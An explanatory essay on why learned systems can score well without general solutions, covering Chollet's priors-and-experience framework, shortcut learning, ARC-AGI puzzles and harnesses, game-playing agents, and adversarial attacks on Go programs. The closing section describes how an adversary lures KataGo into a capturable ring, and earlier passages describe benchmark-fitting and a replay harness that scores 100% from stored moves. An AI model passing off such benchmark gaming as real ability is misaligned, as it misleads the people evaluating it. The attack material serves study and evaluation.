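# How priors and overfitting let learned systems succeed without general solutions

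## What separates success at a task from a general solution?

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a flexible mathematical model, give it cases with the right answers attached, and let an automatic procedure adjust the model until its answers match. They then measure how well the system does a task and publish the score. Two systems with the same score can behave very differently once the task changes. One may have a general solution, a way of doing the task that keeps working in situations unlike those its developers built it for or trained it on. The other may fail as soon as it meets such a situation.

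In his influential paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can get a system to almost any score on a task by building in enough knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. The score then reveals little about the system's own ability to generalise, that is, to handle situations that differ from those it has met.

### Training, testing and distributions

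A high score on the training examples is almost no evidence of a general solution. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained classifiers on the test set as a sanity check. Every image classifier then scored 100% on that set, and the language models scored at least 98.9%. A stored list of answers would have done as well. Developers therefore split their data at random into a training set and a test set, and train only on the first. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." A benchmark is a public test of this kind, on which many teams compete.

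A random split means that the training and test sets come from the same source. This source can be described as a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of case occurs. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) write P_in for the distribution that supplies the training pairs of inputs and correct answers. Test cases drawn from P_in are in-distribution, while those drawn from a different distribution, P_out, are out-of-distribution.

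A held-out case (one kept out of training) is usually not out-of-distribution. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the difference with photographs from camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to record passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten locations in the American Southwest. Then they tested it on held-out pictures from the same ten cameras, taken on odd-numbered days, and from nine cameras that had supplied no training data. When the pictures were cropped to a rectangular box around the animal, the classifier mislabelled 8.14% at the familiar cameras and 19.56% at the new ones. On whole pictures, the figures were 19.06% and 41.04%. The two groups had a similar mix of species and differed mainly in location, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the gap.

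### Two senses of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a system overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on held-out ones, like a student who memorises the answers to last year's exam. Comparing training and test scores reveals the problem, because the training score is well above the test score.

Overfitting can also happen more subtly, when developers look at the test score, change something and test again. After enough rounds, they may have fitted the test set too. The evidence mostly suggests that this harms benchmarks less than statisticians long expected. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where organisers used the data for the final ranking only once, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Fregonara's team chose training settings, such as the learning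 rate, by their test-set scores. Across 36,000 trained models, this inflated scores, but usually by less than the variation between training runs, and the order of the models barely changed.

A system can still overfit in a wider sense, by fitting one kind of case, or one benchmark, and doing worse outside it. Held-out cases of the same kind share whatever peculiarity the system has fitted, so it scores well on them too, and testing on them doesn't reveal the overfitting.

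In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether success on a benchmark reflects a more general ability. One benchmark they audited was CALVIN, in which a simulated robot arm carries out chains of five instructions at a table with blocks on it. The score is the average number of instructions completed. They first generated new test sequences with the benchmark's official generator. Scores moved by at most 0.11, so the control programs had not simply fitted the particular test sequences. Next they changed the blocks' starting positions, which vary within a certain range in training but are fixed in the official test. With new positions drawn from the training range, the best of the three programs fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the other two lost 0.75 and 0.50. Because training had covered that range, unfamiliar positions are a poor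 explanation for the drop. Part of it may mean only that the official positions are easier than average, but 4.17 still overstates how well the best program performs from other positions.

A system that never trained on a benchmark can still come to fit it, often through changes its developers make. *Life After Benchmark Saturation (2026)*, a case study of the AI agent benchmark CORE-Bench, describes how developers adjust an agent's instructions, tools and time limits in response to the failures they observe on a fixed set of tasks. Each repair raises the score, but some suit only that benchmark. Tests of current language models show a similar pattern, which critics call "benchmaxxing". According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating (2026)*, strong results on familiar tasks drop sharply when someone slightly alters the requirements or the starting code.

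### Shortcuts

Overfitting in the wider sense often results from a particular rule the system has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Their standard example is a classifier that identifies cows by detecting grass. Most photographs of cows show grass, so it labels most of them correctly, including held-out ones, but it fails on a cow at the beach. Beery and colleagues reported a real case in which a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a picture of cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

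Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a nested series of rules. Of the rules that get the training cases right, some fail on held-out cases from the same source, which is textbook overfitting. Of the rules that pass the held-out test, some fail on cases from a different source, and these are the shortcuts. What remains is the intended solution. Wen and colleagues express the same idea as average error: a shortcut's error is about equal to the intended solution's on cases from the same source (P_in) and far greater on cases from a different source (P_out). Both definitions depend on what somebody intended. Grass is evidence for cows, and a rule that relies on it counts as a shortcut only because people wanted to detect cows wherever they stand.

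The cow problem has shrunk since 2018 but has not gone away. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted ordinary photographs by whether an object appears with things it is usually seen with or with unusual ones, such as a cow with a clock. Across five families of vision models, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower for the unusual pairings. Larger models had a smaller gap, but more pretraining data did not reduce it. A gap of that size means that the models rely partly on context, but far from entirely. Standard benchmarks don't reveal this reliance, because their test photographs contain the same common pairings as the training photographs.

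### Why the data cannot choose the rule

Chollet gives a small example of two rules that fit the same data. Each point on a line is labeled True or False. The training set has two points, x = −0.75, which is False, and x = 0.15, which is True. One of the shortest programs that labels both correctly is "x is above 0". But it labels a third point, x = −0.1, as False when the correct label is True.

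A longer program would have labeled the new point correctly. It stores both training points and gives every new point the label of the nearest one. The new point is 0.25 from the True point and 0.65 from the False one, so the program labels it True. In effect, its boundary is at −0.3, halfway between the two stored points, while the short program's boundary is at 0.

Chollet argues that the simplest rule for past cases discards whatever those cases did not require, even though future cases may require it. Here the short program discards the positions of the training points. The example is a little loaded, because if the third point's label had been False, the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong, and nothing in the first two points favours either outcome. The example does show that several rules can fit every case seen so far, though not why training so often settles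 on a shortcut. Something besides the data has to determine which rule is used. In the longer program, it is the assumption that neighbouring points tend to share a label.

### Priors and experience

An assumption like that is a prior. A prior is anything relevant to a task that a system has before it starts learning the task. Priors can come from a system's design, as when a programmer writes chess knowledge into a chess program. Animals get priors from evolution, and a language model gets priors for a new task from its earlier training. Only relevant information counts, so even a large store of facts about the weather gives a system no priors about chess.

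Chollet defines experience as the relevant information a system receives while learning the task, counting only what is new to that system. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, its experience consists of those ten steps, even if it completes the other ninety. A slow learner that needs the whole course has a hundred steps of experience. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which weighs the skill a system gains against its priors and experience together.

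### Levels of generalisation

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how much novelty a system can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. *Local generalisation* is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution after training on a dense sample of it, as when a classifier tells cats from dogs in new photographs. *Broad generalisation* is the ability to handle a category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Extreme generalisation* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet knew of no examples except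 humans and possibly other animals.

An ordinary held-out test measures only local generalisation. In 2019, Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had got beyond that level. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) have since written in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering) can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their existing knowledge, but still need broad knowledge of the task's field.

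Whether a situation counts as new also depends on whose experience is considered. *System-centric generalisation*, the kind that statistical theory deals with, requires only that the situation is new to the system. *Developer-aware generalisation* requires that it is also new to the people who built the system. Suppose an engineer studies a few hundred pictures and writes fixed rules for sorting them. Every picture is new to the program, including those the engineer used to write its rules. Chollet therefore treats the developer as part of the system.

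Learning systems can also succeed at a task without a general solution. An agent trained on many artificial games similar to those in a test may win a game it has never played, although its developers knew what kind of game to expect. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) calls this domain-specific overfitting. It is overfitting in the wider sense, because the agent is fitted to a whole family of games rather than to the cases in a single benchmark.

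### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), to measure developer-aware generalisation. Each puzzle in its first two versions typically has three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides towards a blue one until they touch. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second grid, including its height and width. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours, and only an exactly correct grid counts. Chollet originally allowed three attempts; the current rules allow two.

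Each puzzle has its own rule, and a test-taker's only direct evidence of it is a handful of example pairs. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. They assume only Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions about objects, agents, number and space that people are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology. The organisers keep some puzzles private for official scoring so that developers cannot study them beforehand.

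## How does built-in knowledge let a system succeed without generalising?

A programmer can write a chatbot as a long list of rules, such as printing the refund policy when a user asks about refunds. The chatbot may answer the questions its rules cover perfectly, but nobody expects it to handle one the programmer left out, and adding a rule for that question doesn't help it answer any others. Chollet treats such a chatbot as a pure case of success through priors, because the programmer supplies everything it needs before anyone uses it.

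He argues that only the programmer shows intelligence, because the programmer, unlike the program, could move on to a different problem. He compares the program to the ink and paper someone used to write down a proof.

### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without the abilities that many researchers had assumed a machine would need. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had written in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which is true of human players. Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest play. According to Chollet, neither the program nor what its makers had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

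Unlike the chatbot, Deep Blue played well in positions that its engineers had never seen, and it beat a player whom none of them could have beaten, so its skill at chess was not simply theirs. But it could not acquire another skill. If the rules had changed how bishops move, a good human player would have adjusted within a few games, whereas Deep Blue's engineers would have had to rewrite the program. Chollet's argument is about this ability to adapt, so it holds even for a program that outplays its makers.

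### Hand-written operations for ARC puzzles

A test made of unfamiliar puzzles is harder to beat with built-in knowledge, because developers can't write down the answers beforehand. They can still write down the operations that solutions are likely to need. In 2020 the competition site Kaggle hosted the first contest on ARC puzzles, with 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private test puzzles by brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations.

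Such an operation might rotate a grid, crop it to its largest shape or swap two colours. The computer strings operations together into short programs and runs each on the puzzle's example pairs. When a program turns every first grid into the correct second grid, the computer applies it to the new grid. A library of 100 operations would give 10,000 two-step programs and a million three-step ones, which a computer can check quickly.

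The private puzzles were new to the contestants as well as to their programs, so the 20% reflects some developer-aware generalisation. The winning program could combine its operations in ways that nobody had planned. But it could not add operations to its library, so it could not solve a puzzle that needed a missing one, however long it searched. People had already decided which operations such puzzles tend to need. This approach dominated ARC for the next three years.

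### A harness for ARC-AGI-3

With language models, much of the human contribution can be in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Before the test launched, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

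A long game produces more grids than a model can process at once, so one harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme split in the results, with two examples from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, where 100% means roughly that it needed as few moves as a typical successful human. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

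The model was the same throughout, so the gain on TR87 came from the harness. The model could already read the grids and send moves, but someone who saw only the 97.1% would credit it with an ability that depended on outside help. *ARC-AGI-3* also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games. The two examples don't quite support that, because neither game was among the three that the harness targeted, and it succeeded on one and failed on the other. An agent by the same Duke researchers has a self-reported score of 50.2% on the public games in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which also suggests that such help works on some games and not others.

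Harnesses vary enormously in how much information about the test they contain. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released one that, like the rule-list chatbot, relies on stored answers: it scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players. General settings for managing memory are at the other extreme, because they contain no information about any game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with similar features, reached 99.9% on games outside the public set, against 62.7% with the standard harness. A low score without such settings may therefore mean that the model kept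 losing its earlier reasoning, and a high score with them is much better evidence of generalisation than a replay.

### Why no system can do without priors

Although built-in knowledge can let a system succeed without generalising, a system with no priors could not generalise at all. The No Free Lunch theorem formalises this point. As Chollet states it, any two optimisation algorithms have the same average performance across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

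The same holds for learning from examples. Suppose a program is given some labelled points on a line and must label ten more as True or False. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of correct labels, and whatever the program answers for a given point is right in 512 of them. Averaged over all 1,024 sets, it therefore gets five of the ten right, the same as tossing a coin. A program that copies the label of the nearest known point does no better on this average than one that always gives the opposite of that label.

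A program can beat chance only if some outcomes are more likely than others and its assumptions favour the likely ones. The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and in most of those the labels have no more pattern than noise. Chollet points out that the tasks people care about come from a universe with particular laws of physics, which makes them a much narrower set. Within that set, a single assumption, such as that neighbouring points tend to share a label, can help with a huge number of tasks. Some methods can therefore work better than others in practice, and not every task needs its own hand-written solution.

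Human intelligence depends on such assumptions too. People shown a few points on a map can find a nearly shortest route through all of them by eye. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a computer following the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet takes this as a sign that human intelligence is itself specialised, with priors that suit navigation but not the reversed task.

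### Core Knowledge and a video game

Priors differ in how many tasks they help with. A table of chess openings helps only with chess, while the assumption that an object still exists when something hides it helps in almost any physical setting, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Core Knowledge consists of broad assumptions like this one. *ARC-AGI-3* allows its games to rely on object persistence, basic geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. It excludes letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go", all of which people have to learn from their culture.

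Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids spikes and monsters to fetch a key and open a door. They told players only to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys. They then redrew the graphics to remove particular cues, but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

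| What the graphics concealed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What each object is (misleading pictures) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| What each object is, and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Which surfaces one can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Which surfaces one can walk on or climb, with no two looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
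| All of these cues | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When every cue was gone, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that the team had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average may well understate the difficulty. Without usable priors, many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game, which is what critics object to in machines.

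Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, matter more than specific ones, such as knowing what a key is for. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that priors matter, because the version that hid the objects' locations also hid their identities. Hiding identities added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding locations as well added another 3.4, for a total of 7.7 minutes. The difference between the two increases is fairly small.

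The team also needed to check that the new graphics weren't simply harder to look at. They trained a learning program on a smaller game, which people finished in about 3,000 key presses and the program in about 4 million. Hiding the objects' identities, their locations or the climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, which had no prior knowledge of these things. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its convolutional network, a design that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture. This gave a program meant to represent learning from nothing a built-in assumption, or prior, about visual similarity.

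Even a broad prior can mislead. In another game by the same team, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. The designers had hidden rewards in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people.

### Solving puzzles with structure and no pretraining

Besides supplying facts or ready-made operations, a designer can build in a prior by choosing what a system can represent easily, then leaving it to find the particular rule. Liao and Gu (2025) did this with CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Most recent ARC solvers start from a model trained on huge amounts of text or on many puzzles. CompressARC instead starts each puzzle with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 adjustable numbers and learns only from that puzzle's grids.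 It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in about 20 minutes each.

CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle, on the principle that the shortest description that reproduces the known grids probably captures the rule behind them. The network takes in a set of random numbers, z, and turns them into all the puzzle's grids, including the missing answer. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of z to make this sum as small as possible:

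L = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + cross-entropy(output, known grids)

The first term measures how much information z carries about the puzzle, by comparing its adjusted distribution q with a standard bell curve p. The second measures how much more information is needed to turn the network's output into the known grids. Storing every cell in z would shrink the second term but make the first very large. A regularity that all the examples share takes less information, because the network can reuse it for each grid. The sum leaves out the missing answer, so the network fills it in with whatever its regularities produce.

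The design of a system affects which regularities it can represent easily, and Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge into theirs. By default, the network treats all colours alike, as well as all rotations, mirror images and orderings of the examples. It has operations for shifting a pattern by one cell and for carrying information across the grid, and separate storage for particular combinations of properties. In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and a box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on, with red at the top and blue at the bottom. After training, Liao and Gu looked in the storage for combinations of colour and direction and found a table matching the two. They had supplied the empty table, and the system had filled it in from the examples.

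A standard image network, trained in the same way on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75%. It lacked both the special design and the search for a short description, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The design clearly mattered, because CompressARC's failures follow from it. For instance, its layers can extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one. Liao and Gu also used the public training puzzles to guide their engineering, although the system never trained on them. CompressARC solved 34.75% of those puzzles, perhaps because they are easier or the design suits them better.

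A 2024 brute-force search over hand-written rules, which also involved no training, solved 40% of a different, private set, so CompressARC would rank below it on scores alone. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes priors and experience into account. CompressARC needs almost no experience but has a good deal of built-in structure, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

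### Should developers build knowledge in?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that developers should resist the temptation to build in their own knowledge of a field. In his account of AI's history, doing so helps for a while, but general methods with more computing power eventually overtake the resulting systems. He cites Deep Blue as an example of a general method, because its massive search beat programs that relied more on human understanding of chess. Chollet cites the same machine as an extreme case of built-in knowledge. Both descriptions are fair, because Deep Blue used a general technique, search, that its engineers had tailored to chess.

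The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued the opposite a year earlier, in "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and DeepMind described it as starting from a blank slate. Marcus replied that people had built in the rules of each game and a procedure for searching ahead. He wanted AI researchers to study which innate machinery a system needs instead of trying to minimise it.

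Sutton and Marcus agree on more than it seems. Sutton accepts building in general methods for search and learning, and Marcus is not asking for tables of chess openings. They disagree about knowledge that is broader than chess openings but more specific than a general learning method. Sutton's essay names space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things developers should leave a system to discover. That list is close to a list of Core Knowledge, and Marcus wants this sort of machinery built in.

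In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted its method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to prove theorems. The method turned out to be general, although people had to set up each new problem as a game.

By 2025 language models had complicated the argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton criticised them for relying on human knowledge from text instead of learning from their own experience. Marcus was still arguing for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules.

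Some evidence from 2026 supports Sutton's view that general systems take over what people once built by hand. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas in harnesses will become part of the models themselves, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an add-on to GPT-3. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze game, it first wrote a program for navigation, then others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. By contrast, in 2020 a person had to write the operations for an ARC solver. However, Astra's general ability came from training on a vast amount of human work, so its success gives little support to Sutton's case against relying on human knowledge.

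### Telling the two kinds of prior apart

During the argument over OpenAI's settings, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that the provider had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. This rule of thumb is easy to apply, but applying it means judging a component by its origin. The Duke harness fails because researchers built it for ARC-AGI-3, even though its code for searching a long record would be useful for many other tasks.

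A more direct test is to compare the system with and without the component on a range of tasks that outsiders write and the developers have not seen. Both versions stay frozen so that nobody can repair them. If the component helps only with the tasks its makers had in mind, it is a substitute for generalisation. If it also helps with the new tasks, and the system still has to work out each solution for itself, the component is making generalisation possible. The replay harness would fail this test, since a recording of one game is useless in another. CompressARC's table for colours and directions should do better, because it can hold whatever pairing a new puzzle uses.

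The tasks should require different solutions from the familiar ones while keeping the broad assumption true. Otherwise even a good prior will fail, as people's assumptions did in the princess game. There also have to be enough tasks to show how much the prior helps, since it can help a little or a lot. The Opus 4.6 experiment was close to the right design, because one model played unseen games with and without the harness. But a success on TR87 and a failure on BP35 cannot establish how widely the harness helps.

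## How does training on enough situations let an agent succeed without generalising?

Developers can also get a high score from a program with almost no built-in knowledge by giving it enough experience. Chollet illustrates this with a hashtable, a data structure for looking up stored items quickly. Suppose a program plays a video game using a table of situations, each stored with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes its action.

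This program learns, because each new entry can improve its play. It can also handle situations slightly different from those in the table. Its rule for measuring similarity determines how different they can be, and that rule stays the same as the table grows. More entries fill the gaps between known situations but don't help with situations far from all of them. Chollet argues that such a table would still be enough to "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data, including any video game.

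### What it costs to fill the table

Suppose a situation has d features, such as the player's position, height and speed, and each feature has ten distinguishable values. A table covering every combination needs 10ᵈ entries, which is 1,000 for three features and ten billion for ten. The table can have some gaps if the agent uses the nearest entry when there is no exact match. If five values per feature are enough, ten features need only 5¹⁰ entries, or about ten million, but each further feature still multiplies the total by five.

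A program that encountered one new situation per second would get through the thousand in 17 minutes and the ten billion in 317 years. With a simulator, developers can run 100,000 copies of the game at once and cover the ten billion in about 28 hours. They can also restart a game after a failure without doing any damage, and the game calculates the score automatically.

A car on a real road has none of these advantages. An hour of driving experience takes an hour to collect, a crash may kill someone, and nobody can produce rare situations on demand. Nobody has a complete list of the features that will matter, either. In 2019 Chollet cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive from labelled examples alone.

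Simulation can sometimes help with physical tasks. OpenAI (2019) trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation, and the real hand could then turn a block to a desired position. But the simulation must be close enough to reality, and OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience its methods needed could be impractical outside a game or simulator.

Even with a simulator, no one can fill a complete table for a complicated game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and although most never arise in sensible play, a strong program still meets many it has never seen. A complete table is therefore an extreme case. Chollet made the more contestable claim that the deep neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar to such a table, in that they could reach any level of skill, but only after training on a dense sample of the situations they would face. Much of the evidence on whether he was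 right comes from game-playing agents.

### Memorised moves in Atari games

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. For years, researchers mostly tested such agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console.

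In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every game began in the same state, and the same joystick moves always had the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of moves, without responding to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines a program built to do this, called the Brute. The Brute records the sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

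Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions". At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for this, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image.

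| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 60% of its score on every game, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. DQN was therefore not replaying a fixed sequence of actions. It may still have learned responses that work only in the particular levels it trained on, because sticky actions leave those levels unchanged. A 2018 study by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that agents could memorise individual computer-generated mazes, and that sticky actions often failed to prevent this.

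### Testing agents on new levels

A more direct test is to train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on others. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) did this with a game called Zelda. Agents trained on a single level scored close to the maximum there, but on other levels they often did worse than a program that moved at random. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

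In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed a simple game called CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

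The team trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on a constant stream of new levels. Every agent got the same total amount of play. The team then tested each agent on unseen levels from the same generator. They ran the experiment with both a small neural network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Number of training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
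|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent that has mastered a hundred levels of a simple game but fails on a third of new ones is badly overfitted, and the small network needed far more than 1,000 levels to overcome this. That fits Chollet's description. However, the deeper network solved 96% of new levels after seeing only 4,000 of the roughly four billion that the generator can produce. This is much better than we could expect from a table that compares screen images. A network can also learn which differences between situations matter, whereas the table's similarity rule is fixed.

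After training on the same 4,000 levels, the deeper network solved 96% of new levels and the small network solved 78%. How well a system handles new levels after a given amount of training therefore also depends on its design, which is a prior.

Other games gave similar results. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost all of the games, and some needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks again generalised better.

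The Procgen team also imitated the Atari arrangement by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. An agent moved on to the next level only after completing the current one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Chollet's further objection applies even to the agents that did well. New levels from the same generator are in-distribution, so success on them shows only local generalisation. Developers who have the generator can also produce as much training data as they like, as the CoinRun team did for the agents in the last row of its table.

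### OpenAI Five

OpenAI applied the same approach to a much harder game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team can see only part of the map. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, learned by playing against current and earlier versions of itself. By OpenAI's count, it played for the equivalent of 45,000 years in ten months. A person who played eight hours a day for twenty years would accumulate less than seven years of play. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

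Chollet called the agent very brittle, because players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its release to the public. The published results give this claim only limited support. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 public teams over four days and won 99.4% of them. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and leaving those out lowers its win rate to 99.0%.

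Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one of them won ten games and three others won three in a row. A few teams may well have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly, but we would need to know how often those teams lost before calling their methods reliable. The public also had only four days to search for weaknesses.

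The agent's limited set of heroes is stronger evidence for Chollet's view. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI spent several weeks training versions with up to 25, which reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players but were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the championship match. Expanding the set therefore required a lot of further training. This doesn't show that the agent's existing skill was useless with new heroes, because people also need practice with an unfamiliar hero.

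In one respect the agent generalised more than its developers at OpenAI expected. It could play alongside humans without further training, even though all its teammates in training had been copies of itself. The developers had assumed that this would need dedicated training.

### Strong Go programs that lose to weak players

A program can do well against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that a determined attacker can find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, trained on games against itself, with a search through possible future moves. With enough search, it plays far better than any human.

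The team trained an attacking program, or adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on a position to see its response, but had no access to the network's internal settings. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The team blocked the trick and trained again.

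The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring before KataGo reacts. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

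Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it did not defeat KataGo by being a better Go player. Its method also worked against other superhuman Go programs it had never played. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

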